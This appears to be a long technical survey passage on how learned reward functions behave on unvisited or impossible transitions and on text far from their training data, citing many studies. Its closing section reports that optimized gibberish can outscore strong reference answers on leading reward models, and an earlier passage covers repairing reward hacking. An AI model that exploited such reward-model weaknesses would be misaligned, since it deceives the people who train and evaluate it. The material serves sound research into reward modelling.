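Gleave and colleagues deliberately included impossible transitions because a step that cannot happen during training may become possible after deployment. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but a system learns to prefer A to C and C to B. While A is available, the system goes to A and looks perfectly trained. If A becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. Testing the trained policy only in its original environment would miss this mistake.

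"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" gives a second example on a grid of nine squares, with two reward functions called Path and Cliff. If every move succeeds, both have the same best policy. If the floor is slippery, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour to avoid the risk of falling, while the best policy for Path does not. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, which reflects a difference that appears only when the dynamics change.

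EPIC also did well in a practical test using two versions of the point maze with the wall in different places. Reward functions that had a low EPIC distance from the true one in the first maze produced good policies in both. However, the test was a favourable one for EPIC. As Wulfe and colleagues observe, the true reward in that environment depends only on the state and action, so the learned models tended to ignore the next state, and impossible next states could do little harm.

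Wrong values can still harm a policy when the outcomes are rare but possible. In the same maze, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage that matched the true one everywhere except near a distant spot, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal. Random exploration seldom reached that spot, so on transitions from random actions Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017, compared with 0.069 for a model learned from preferences. The distance rose to 0.397 only when the sample mixed random and expert behaviour, and so covered more of the maze. A policy trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4, against −5.19 for one trained on the true reward. Errors near one reachable spot made the policy much worse, whereas random values on every impossible transition in Bouncing Balls had no effect.

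Whether EPIC's distance of 0.642 for the noisy reward is a mistake therefore depends on whether the environment will stay the same. If it will, the distance is badly misleading, and a measure that follows the dynamics is better. If the environment may change, the large distance is a fair warning, because comparisons of possible behaviour could never have determined the reward's values for impossible transitions. Someone who planned to use the noisy reward in a world where balls can teleport would need to know that its values for teleporting balls are meaningless.

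## When values on outcomes that never happen do change behaviour

An arbitrary value on an unreachable transition is harmless because it has zero weight in the expected return of every policy. An unvisited transition gains positive weight when a new policy enters a region that the old one avoided, and a previously impossible transition can gain weight when the environment changes. Some learning algorithms can go wrong even while the weight stays at zero, because they choose what to do using a network's estimates for untried actions or nonexistent states.

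### A new policy can enter an unvisited region

In the Start and Vault example, going left earns a reward of 1 and going right earns a reward of 0.6. A reward model can overrate going right without harm as long as its score stays below 1. The same kind of limit applies to whole regions that the best policy avoids. Skalse and colleagues prove that rewards there can vary "greatly, but not arbitrarily" if the best policy is to stay the same.

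Let Ψ(s) be the value of state s, meaning the highest expected return available from it. If each action has a single outcome, an action a that leads from a visited state s to an unvisited state s′ stays unattractive as long as

R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) < Ψ(s).

Suppose going right leads to a side room instead of ending the episode. Start is worth 1, and γ is 0.9. If the reward model's values make the room worth 10, the left side of the inequality is R + 9, so the best policy stays the same only if R, the reward for stepping into the room, is below −8. Data from a policy that always goes left don't help the model set R correctly.

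McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested what happens when a new policy is trained on such a reward model. They first trained a policy and a reward model together, using simulated preferences computed from a known reward. They then froze the reward model and trained a second policy on it from scratch. Most earlier work had reported only how well the policy trained alongside the reward model performed, although that policy's behaviour supplies the reward model's training data.

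One environment was a grid with two rooms joined by a doorway, where the system earned reward for staying in the inner room. The first policy mostly stayed there, so the data contained little about the outer room, and the reward networks gave some states in it spuriously high rewards. Some of the second policies did much better than the first, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. Averaging five reward networks lowered the spurious rewards, and all of the second policies then did at least as well as the first. The averaging hardly changed the first policy, so a developer who watched only that policy would have missed the problem.

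McKinney and colleagues found a different pattern in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. When they gave the first policy more training between rounds of data collection, it earned more reward, but the second policies earned less, even though the number of comparisons stayed the same. With 8 million steps of training, most of the comparisons were between clips of good running. They suggest that the reward model then had too little data on how bad running turns into good running to guide an untrained policy. They found no significant effect of this kind in their grid experiments.

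Some learned rewards avoid this failure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method for correcting a faulty reward function with feedback. New policies trained on the corrected functions performed nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used.

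### How small a leak is enough

The Vault's value of 1,000 is irrelevant only while the lock never fails. For a Vault worth V whose lock fails with probability q, going right is worth

0.6(1 − q) + Vq.

This equals 1, the value of going left, when q = 0.4 / (V − 0.6). With V = 1,000, the break-even probability is about 0.0004, and at q = 0.001 going right is worth 0.5994 + 1 = 1.5994. The break-even probability is about 29% for V = 2 and one in 2.5 million for V = 1 million. Large negative values are just as dangerous when the better action can lead to them. If going left sometimes opened a Vault worth −1,000, the best policy would switch to going right at almost the same failure rate, about 0.0004.

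### Rewards learned in one environment and used in another

Developers often learn a reward in a simulator and then use it to train a robot for a real building, where floors are slippery and doors stick. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned in the simulator may guarantee little about how the robot behaves in the building.

Let τ₁ be the transition probabilities in the simulator, τ₂ those in the building, and R₁ the true reward. Now pick any function L(s, a) whatsoever. There is always a second reward function R₂ that has the same average as R₁ for every state and action in the simulator, but for which

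E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = L(s, a), with S′ drawn from τ₂,

wherever the two sets of probabilities differ. Data that reveal only the simulator's averages cannot distinguish R₁ from R₂, yet in the building R₂ could reward anything.

The action that leads to the hall or the cellar with equal probability has true rewards of 2 for the hall and 0 for the cellar, which average 1. False rewards of −29 for the hall and 31 for the cellar have the same average. If the real probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the true average rises to 1.2, but the false average drops to −5. A smaller change in the probabilities requires more extreme false rewards to produce the same drop. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, they would have to be −299 and 301. A cap on the size of rewards therefore limits the harm from a slight mismatch in probabilities, but the theorem assumes no cap.

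Skalse and Abate strengthen the result by showing that, even if the two environments differ in only one state, some reward functions that fit the data are at the greatest possible STARC distance from each other in the new environment. Their example is a grid whose edges wrap around. During training the floor is slippery, so the action "right" moves the system straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 for each of these moves, and another could give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, so "right" earns an average of 1 under both. If leftward moves earn the opposite amounts and straight moves up or down earn 0, the two functions give every action the same average reward. On a floor with good grip, "right" always goes straight, so the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going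 left.

Changing only the discount rate can cause a similar failure, because potential shaping cancels out only at the rate it was designed for. Suppose a reward function includes shaping for γ = 0.9 that gives one stop along a detour a potential of −1,000 and every other state a potential of 0. The shaping then adds −900 to the reward for the step to that stop and 1,000 to the reward for the step away from it. After discounting, these sum to zero at γ = 0.9 but to 50 at γ = 0.95, which could make the detour the best route.

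These theorems concern the worst reward function that fits the data, and the one a network learns may do less harm. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reports mixed results for networks trained on an expert's behaviour in small grid worlds. Adding a second goal block distorted the network's outputs, but the policy trained on them was still good. In another changed grid, the learned reward favoured going to an object that destroyed the goal, even though doing so would have earned a true return of zero.

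Whether the transfer theorem applies also depends on the kind of data. It covers anything that a developer could calculate from the expected returns of actions, including expert demonstrations under the standard models. Unlimited comparisons of short clips provide more information, because they determine the reward of each possible transition separately. They would show that the hall is worth 2 and the cellar 0, so changing the odds, for example from equal to 60–40, would do no harm. They would still provide no information about a step that was impossible in the simulator but is possible in the building, so even a reward model trained on ideal comparisons is not safe against new kinds of event.

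The theorem also requires a reward that depends on the next state. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove that rewards depending only on the state and action can transfer. Demonstrations from one expert can be enough if the transition probabilities change only slightly. Demonstrations from two experts with the same goal can be enough for any change in those probabilities, provided the experts' environments differ sufficiently.

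An example with two states and two actions shows why "sufficiently" matters. In one environment the expert's actions have no effect, and in the other they have almost none. The demonstrations therefore fit the true reward and its negative almost equally well. A policy trained on the negative does badly in a third environment, where the actions do matter. The positive results also assume that every policy has at least a minimum chance of being in each state, so they do not cover a locked Vault.

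*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which the learner chooses the environments where an expert demonstrates a task. The learner first cycles through all the available environments, then requests demonstrations in the one that would add the most information. The method learned equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. The bound on its error across those environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, but in an environment outside the set, some error may remain even with unlimited demonstrations. Villin and colleagues note that demonstrations in one environment, however many, cannot reveal changes to the reward at states that are unreachable there. To learn the Vault's value, a developer would need a version of the environment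 in which someone can open it, or an assumption that ties its value to states people can reach.

### Value estimates for actions that nobody tried

Even when every reward is correct, a system can go wrong because of its estimates of future reward. Many algorithms learn a function Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Q-learning, a classic method, moves each estimate towards the target

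r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded reward and the maximum runs over every action a′ in the next state. Correcting one estimate with another in this way is called bootstrapping.

The maximum causes errors when the system learns from a fixed data set, because it includes actions that never appear in the data. Suppose a robot's log contains only the action "forward" at a doorway, which is worth 5. The network outputs 50 for "spin", an untried and worthless action. With γ = 0.9 and no reward along the way, the step that leads to the doorway gets a target of 45 instead of 4.5, and the step before that gets 40.5 instead of 4.05. Both estimates end up ten times too high, even though the log covers both steps well.

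*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls this extrapolation error. Estimates can be too low or too high, but taking the maximum favours those that are too high. A system that can act in its environment will try the overrated action and correct its estimate when the result is worse than predicted, but a system that learns only from a fixed data set can't make that correction.

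They demonstrated the problem with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One system controlled the robot and recorded its experience, while another used the same algorithm but learned only from the record. Fujimoto and colleagues tried three kinds of record:

- a varied record of 1 million steps with a lot of random noise in the actions
- a record that both systems learned from while the first was still practising
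- 1 million steps by an expert

In all three cases, the system that learned only from the record did much worse than the system that produced the record. The shared record is the strongest evidence, because both systems trained on identical data and the gap still appeared in every trial. With the expert's record, the learner soon switched to actions the expert had not taken, because it overestimated their value. As a remedy, Fujimoto and colleagues proposed using another network to suggest only actions similar to those in the data, then choosing among them by estimated value.

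The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the maximum as dangerous when learning from fixed data. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) repeats Fujimoto and colleagues' point that reweighting the recorded steps cannot fix the error, because no weighting can add an action that is missing from the data.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measured where the overrated actions lie. The researchers fitted value networks to recorded actions from standard data sets, then searched for the actions with the highest estimated values. Each action is a list of motor commands, and the table gives its average size as a share of the maximum.

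| Data set | Recorded actions | Actions with the highest estimates |
|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| pen-cloned | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| antmaze-umaze-diverse | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| antmaze-ultra-diverse | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The highest estimates were nearly always for the most extreme commands the robot could carry out. The paper attributes this to common neural networks extrapolating in roughly straight lines beyond their data. If the estimates are rising at the edge of the data, they keep rising until the commands reach their limit. Layer normalization, which limits how large a network's outputs can grow, hardly changed these figures.

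### Planners that aim for states they cannot reach

Some systems plan by generating possible future states and choosing one as a target. They rate each target by the reward expected along the way plus the discounted value of arriving. If the system can never reach the target, the value of arriving is meaningless, but a planner that does not check whether the target is reachable will include it anyway.

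In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) studied this in a small grid game. The player must find a sword and a shield while avoiding lava, then defeat a monster. Some generated targets were permanently impossible, such as a grid with no player in it. Others had become impossible, such as a state without the sword after the player had picked it up, because players cannot drop items. For a planner called Skipper, about 3% of generated targets were permanently impossible and about 5% were out of reach from the current state.

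Zhao and colleagues added a filter that estimates how many steps the system needs to reach a target. The estimate for a state is one more than the estimate for the next state. It is zero once the system has arrived, and infinite if the episode ends first. Training therefore pushes the estimate for an impossible target up without limit, so the planner can reject targets the system has almost no chance of reaching in the time allowed.

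A system never reaches an impossible target, so a filter trained only on targets the system has reached may rate impossible ones as reachable. Zhao and colleagues therefore also trained the filter on targets from the generator and on states from other episodes. In their main experiments, half of the training pairs came from within one episode, a quarter from other episodes and a quarter from the generator.

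They trained Skipper on 50 layouts of the game and tested it on new ones. With the filter, it chose impossible targets less often and performed better. The filter also helped LEAP, which plans a chain of subgoals and can fail if even one of them is impossible. Dyna generates next states to create simulated experience. When a generated state is impossible, bootstrapping still makes its estimated value part of the estimate for a real state, which affects behaviour. Rejecting these updates significantly improved performance. The games were small enough for the researchers to calculate exactly which targets were reachable and check the filter against the results. It is less certain how well the filter works in environments where nobody can do this.

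### When training on one region changes another

Fitting arbitrary values to impossible outcomes can shift a neural network's scores for real ones, because both depend on the same weights. For example, a reward model with a single weight, r = w · x, fits a real outcome with x = 1 and a reward of 1 exactly when w = 1. If the training data also includes an impossible outcome with x = 10 and an arbitrary label of 0, the least-squares fit becomes w = 1/101, and the real outcome's score falls to about 0.01. A second feature that marked impossible outcomes would let the model fit both labels exactly, so the size of the shift depends on how well the network's features separate real outcomes from impossible ones.

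The paper on infeasible actions provides evidence that the values a network gives to impossible actions can change behaviour. The researchers trained value networks to give the lowest possible value to motor commands at least 100 times beyond the robot's limits. The robot can't carry out these commands in any state, but penalizing them still improved results. The penalty was meant to lower the estimates for extreme commands that the robot can carry out. Performance fell when the penalized commands were closer to the limit, which suggests that the penalty had begun to distort estimates for useful actions. The penalty made almost no difference to an algorithm that never uses estimates for untried actions, which scored 81.1, 60.6 and 37.3 on three mazes with the penalty and 83.0, 60.4 and 36.6 without it.

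A similar effect occurs in policies. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, use the example of a game in which the action "descend" works only on a staircase. In the corridor that leads there, descending achieves nothing, so training lowers its probability. The shared weights also lower it at the staircase, before the system has ever arrived. For a policy that starts with n equally likely actions, Zabounidis and colleagues prove that

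π(descend | staircase) ≤ e^(−K) / n.

K grows with each training update, and faster when the network represents the staircase and the corridor similarly. With ten actions and K = 5, the probability falls from 10% to less than 0.07%. The proof covers policies whose final layer is a weighted sum of fixed features. In deep networks, Zabounidis and colleagues measured correlations of 0.4 to 0.8 between the features of states where an action works and the features of states where it does not. These correlations met the condition for suppression.

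Removing unusable actions from the policy's options prevents the suppression, but this requires a list of which actions are usable. Zabounidis and colleagues trained the network to predict that list as well. The system scored 43.2 with the predicted list, compared with 43.9 with the correct one.

These experiments concern value networks and policies rather than reward models. Ordinary comparison data contain no impossible transitions, so this kind of interference would arise in a reward model only if a developer deliberately trained it on them, for example by adding a penalty for transitions outside the data.

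## What reward models output far from their training data

Ordinary comparison data leave out almost all the text a language model could write, but a reward model scores that text too. If each reply had its own separate score, which scores the data determined would depend only on which replies were compared. In practice, one network computes all the scores, so the scores the data don't determine depend on how the network generalizes to unfamiliar inputs.

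### The comparison graph

Suppose annotators compare reply A with reply B four times and reply C with reply D four times, and A and C each win three. The best fit scores A above B by log 3, about 1.1, and C above D by the same amount. Scores of 1.1, 0, 1.1 and 0 for A, B, C and D achieve this, and so do 1.1, 0, 101.1 and 100, because the fitting formula uses only the difference within each compared pair. In general, the comparisons form a graph in which each reply is a dot and each comparison is an arrow from the winner to the loser. If no arrow connects one part of the graph to the rest, adding a constant to every score in that part doesn't change the likelihood, which is the quantity that fitting maximizes.

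A single comparison between the two pairs doesn't solve the problem. If an annotator prefers A to D, raising the scores of A and B by the same amount makes that result more probable and no other recorded result less probable. The likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the pairs widens, so no finite set of scores is best. The data must also include a win in the other direction, such as C over B.

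In general, for every way of dividing the replies into two groups, each group must contain a reply that beat a reply in the other. Equivalently, it must be possible to get from any reply to any other by following the arrows in the graph. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) credits Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957 with proving that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a unique solution. The solution is unique once the developer has fixed the zero point of the scores, for example by making them sum to zero.

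Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, note that the condition can fail in two ways, either because nobody compared a group with the rest or because the group never won against the rest. In the second case, Butler and Whelan (2004) note in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, the estimated probability of some outcomes becomes exactly 0 or 1, which no finite gap between scores can produce.

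The data used to train reward models usually leave scores undetermined in two ways. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that each reply typically appears in only one comparison, so 100,000 replies form 50,000 unconnected pairs. Adding a constant to both scores in a pair doesn't change the likelihood, so the data don't fix how scores in different pairs compare. Within each pair, the likelihood keeps rising as the preferred reply's lead grows, so no finite gap fits best. Estimating separate scores for N replies from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, or roughly 1.2 million for 100,000 replies, ignoring constant factors. Public chatbot rankings easily have enough comparisons. One cited in the paper had 1.7 million for 130 chatbots.

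### A free constant for every prompt

Annotators normally compare replies to the same prompt, so more comparisons per reply would not connect the whole graph. For example, no arrow runs from a reply about cooking to a reply about tax law. Each prompt therefore has its own free constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states this result as a proposition.

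This constant does no harm in training, because the policy can choose only among replies to the given prompt, and the constant raises all their rewards equally. The starting state's potential plays the same role in potential shaping, since no action can affect it.

Free constants matter more when they separate replies to the same prompt. If each reply had a separate score, a page of random characters that no annotator had judged could score 1,000 above or below the best answer. This difference can affect which reply the policy produces, whereas a constant added to every reply to the prompt cannot.

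Sun and colleagues argue for comparing replies to different prompts, and see no inherent advantage in comparing only replies to the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts would connect the prompts in the graph, but the page of random characters would stay outside it until someone included that page in a comparison.

### What the network adds

Reward models make up for the shortage of comparisons by calculating each score from features of the text, so a comparison between two replies shifts the scores of every reply with similar features. Sun and colleagues liken this to how sports analysts estimate a new team's strength from its players and funding before its first match.

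They also prove that if the true reward is a smooth function of a known set of features, and the network comes close enough to the best fit, the network's predicted preferences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The guaranteed rate of convergence is slower when there are more features. The theorem bounds only the average error over comparisons like those in the data, so it doesn't limit the error for a reply unlike any of them.

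### Networks that continue in a straight line

Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which output zero for any negative input and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exactness at Inference* that a ReLU network divides the input space into regions and applies one linear formula, f(x) = Wx + b, within each. Training can create boundaries between regions only where there are data. The outermost regions have no far edge, so the network keeps applying the same formula there however distant the input is.

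For example, a network that learns f(x) = x² from points between −3 and 3 continues beyond x = 3 along the line 6x − 9, because the curve's slope near that point is about 6. At x = 6 this line gives 27 instead of 36, and at x = 200 it gives 1,191 instead of 40,000.

Other types of unit fail differently. Sigmoid units have bounded outputs, and the output of a network of them levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU units, which are common in language models, are nearly flat on one side and rise in a nearly straight line on the other. Of the 15 GELU networks that Rocha and colleagues trained, 14 had outputs that kept growing on both sides, because the networks contained units facing in each direction and some were always on their rising side.

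A straight continuation is correct when the true function is straight beyond the data. A ReLU network can learn |x| and extend it almost without error if the corner at zero lies inside the training range. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training data that cover only three of them don't determine where the others go.

A reward model can go wrong by extending a trend that holds only within its training data. Suppose annotators compare replies of 50 to 300 words and tend to prefer the longer ones because the short ones leave things out. A model that extended this trend in a straight line would score a 5,000-word reply far above any reply the annotators read.

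Layer normalization can stop this growth. It rescales the values in a layer to a standard average and spread, so making all of them ten times larger changes almost nothing after that step. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. Without layer normalization, there is always some data set for which the expected output grows without limit. With a single such layer anywhere in the network, the expected output is bounded for every data set and every input.

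Small real networks behaved as the theory predicts. Ziomek and colleagues fitted networks with two layers of 128 units to a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Beyond the training data, the outputs of networks without normalization continued whatever trend they had at the edge of the data, while the outputs of networks with normalization soon levelled off. The position of the normalization layer made little difference.

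The guarantee depends on how training chooses the weights. Ziomek and colleagues also prove that some weights fit the training data perfectly but give arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere, even with layer normalization. The bound may be loose, since it covers the worst case and grows with the size of the data set. Bounded scores can still be wrong, as in the robot experiments on infeasible actions, where networks with layer normalization gave their highest estimates to the most extreme commands.

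### Networks that drift towards a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a different pattern in networks with high-dimensional inputs. As images or texts became less like the training data, the networks' outputs often moved towards a single value. That value was usually close to the best constant guess, which is the output that would give the lowest training error if the network ignored its input.

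The experiments used eight data sets, three training objectives and two families of network. In one, a network learned to recognize upright handwritten digits and was then tested on digits rotated by increasing angles. In another, it learned from clear photographs and was tested on noisy ones. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a separate classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier told them apart, the closer the original network's outputs were to the best constant guess.

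"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" traces the drift toward a constant output to the network's inner layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and after training these matrices respond strongly to only a few directions. Features from familiar inputs lie largely along those directions, but features from unfamiliar inputs overlap with them less, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the biases, the fixed numbers that each layer adds whatever the input. In the trained networks, these combined to give roughly the best constant guess.

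Kang and colleagues also used the drift to make a system more cautious. A network predicted the reward for each possible answer when naming the object in a picture. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · (−4) = −3.5 for naming any one class and 0 for declining. As the pictures became noisier, the predictions approached these values, and the system declined more often. An ordinary classifier, which learned only to name the most likely class, almost never declined.

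Unfamiliar inputs do not always move a network's output towards its best constant guess. A network that estimated age from photographs of faces drifted towards that guess when the pictures were blurred, but moved away from it, to higher ages, when they contained specks of noise. It had possibly learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore get an extreme output if it contains something the network responds to strongly.

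### Which pattern to expect from a reward model

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two sets of results by setting out when each applies. A network's output grows linearly when it is an unbounded number, the input has few dimensions and the network has no normalization. The output is more likely to drift towards a constant when the input has many dimensions, the network has normalization layers or the outputs must form a set of probabilities.

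A reward model for text falls between these cases. Its final output is an unbounded number, but its input is high-dimensional, and the language model inside it normally contains many normalization layers. Its input is also bounded, because every token comes from a fixed vocabulary and every reply has a maximum length. On most unfamiliar text, its output is therefore more likely to drift towards a constant than to grow in a straight line. Straight-line growth is a greater concern for a robot whose reward network receives raw measurements of position or speed.

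The constant a reward model would drift towards is harder to predict. Kang and colleagues trained their networks on labels with fixed values, so there was a best constant guess. Training on comparisons doesn't determine one, because a reward model that gives every reply the same score predicts a 50% chance for each comparison. Its average loss is log 2, about 0.69, whether that score is −50 or 50.

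Comparisons also don't determine whether the fallback value is above or below the scores of ordinary replies. If every reply in the data is fluent, the data don't constrain the weight on a fluency feature, just as they didn't constrain the weight on gibberish in the earlier two-feature example. The fluency weight helps determine whether gibberish scores above or below everything in the data. Kang and colleagues' picture-naming system was cautious because its rewards had a meaningful zero, and a developer cannot assume that a reward model fitted to comparisons will be cautious in the same way.

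### Scoring every one-token reply

No one could score every possible reply to a prompt, but it is feasible to score every one-token reply. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply. The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. Besides words in many languages, they include word fragments, pieces of computer code, emoji and control characters, most of which no annotator would have seen as an answer.

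Nine of the ten models came from the top twenty on RewardBench, a public test of how well reward models pick the better of two replies. The tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. The table gives the average and spread of scores for six of the ten, over the tokens all the models share.

| Reward model | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −30.4 | 3.5 |
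| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | −9.3 | 1.0 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | −6.8 | 1.6 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | −5.3 | 1.4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 16.6 | 3.1 |

The averages differ by 47 points, and even two versions of the same Skywork model are 21 points apart. Because the zero point of a fitted score is arbitrary, these gaps do not show that one model rates the tokens more favorably than another. The order of the tokens and the shape of the distribution are more informative.

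In all ten models, most tokens received fairly low scores and a few scored much higher. GRM-Gemma2-2B gave "LOVE" a score of 4.6, about seven standard deviations above the model's average. If the scores followed a bell curve, the highest of 256,000 would be about four and a half standard deviations above the average. The lowest actual scores were about three standard deviations below the average.

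The two GRM models came from the same developer, but their highest- and lowest-scoring words were quite different. The Llama version gave high scores to "freedom" and "opportunity", and the Gemma version to "love", "wonder" and the rare word "sonder". The Gemma version gave its lowest scores mostly to words for violence, along with slurs and profanities, and the Llama version mostly to fragments of code, such as ".assertFalse". Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in rejected replies, so training lowers their scores in every context.

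To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used 1.8 million choices from a website where visitors pick which of two things they rank higher, drawn from more than 7,000 people, objects and ideas. The study measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.55 between two reward models, or agreement on about 78% of pairs, and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking, or about 65%. The visitors were not a representative sample and saw pictures as well as names, so the human figure is only a rough benchmark, but the disagreement among the models doesn't depend on it.

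### Framing and word frequency

Christian and colleagues repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both, so the two sets of scores were not simply opposites. Part of the score seems to measure whether a token is a suitable reply at all, regardless of the question.

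The wording of the question also changed which words the models' scores separated most. When the question was about the best thing, scores differed more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones in nine of the ten models. Negative words showed the larger differences on average when the question was about the worst thing, but this held for only five models. Annotators normally choose the better reply rather than the worse one, and Christian and colleagues suspect that this may make reward models less sensitive at the harmful end of the scale.

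Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. The link was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of it. When the analysis corrected for how positive or negative each word was, the link was significant in two, five and eight models respectively. The effect is uneven, but the content of the answers does not easily explain it. Christian and colleagues suggest that it comes from the language model each reward model was built on, which first learned to predict which words are likely.

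Scores for one-token replies may not carry over to full answers, since one-token replies are unusual text. Christian and colleagues ran an automated search for longer replies that scored very high or very low in GRM-Gemma2-2B. The highest-scoring replies they found to "What is the best thing ever?" were warm but often ungrammatical, and scored up to 9.7. The lowest-scoring were strings of code fragments, and scored as low as −17.0. Both extremes were well outside the range for single tokens.

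### The influence of pretraining

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, examined how the original language model affects these scores. It used lists of words that psychologists have sorted into two groups. "Agency" words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual achievement, and "communion" words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. Across 54 prompts, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing.

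The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma language models gave to these words, even before any fine-tuning. To compare two language models directly, the study treated the change from one to the other as if it were a reward:

r(p, x) = c(p) + β log(π₂(x | p) / π₁(x | p)).

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two models' probabilities for the reply, and c(p) is the free constant for the prompt. Direct preference optimization uses a reward of the same form, so methods without a separate reward model have a version of the same problem with unlikely text. Suppose a meaningless token has a probability of 10⁻¹² under one model and 10⁻⁹ under the other. The logarithm of the ratio is 6.9. For a sensible word with probabilities of 10% and 60%, it is only 1.8. Tokens that both models would almost never output can therefore have very large values.

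Christian and colleagues dealt with this by multiplying each value by the average of the token's two probabilities. The sensible word then gets about 0.63 and the meaningless one almost zero. On this measure, "Freedom" had the highest value for the change from Gemma to Llama, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol.

The study also trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical comparisons and settings. The gap between them was widest at the start and narrowed early in training, but it never closed with about 77,000 comparisons. In runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. An outside developer's Llama and Gemma reward models showed a large gap even after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that developer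 had used a method designed to preserve features of the original language model.

These experiments are the best evidence of what determines a reward model's scores when the comparisons it was trained on don't. The training data contained few direct judgements on whether "freedom" is a better answer than "love", so the reward models kept much of the ordering they inherited. More comparisons can overwrite an inherited preference, but only if they are relevant to it.

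### Random gibberish and selected gibberish

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) scored inputs much further from normal text. Their main tests used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on RewardBench 2, a later version of the same benchmark. For each of 100 prompts, they scored a reference answer by GPT-5, eight strings of 2,048 random tokens, and eight strings from each of two sets of gibberish optimized for high scores.

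| Reply | Average score | Share scoring above the GPT-5 answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| GPT-5 reference answer | +17.48 | Not applicable |
| Selected gibberish, first set | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Selected gibberish, second set | +43.78 | 100% |

The reward model handled random tokens well, scoring them about 21 points below the reference answers on average. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to odds of roughly a billion to one that a person would prefer the reference answer. The scores also varied little, with the eight for a typical prompt ranging from −4.2 to −2.3. Drift towards a constant would produce such a narrow range, but long random strings from the same vocabulary might also score alike because their contents are similar.

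The selected gibberish, by contrast, scored 26 points above the reference answers on average, so the formula predicts that people would prefer it by more than 200 billion to one. Zhang and colleagues also found gibberish that scored above the reference answers on another reward model, built on Qwen.

Both results can hold because random samples give very little information about extremes. None of the 800 random strings beat its reference answer, which suggests that fewer than about 0.4% of all such strings would. But with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are around 10¹⁰⁴⁶⁰ strings of that length. Even if only one in a billion scored above a good answer, about 10¹⁰⁴⁵¹ strings would do so.

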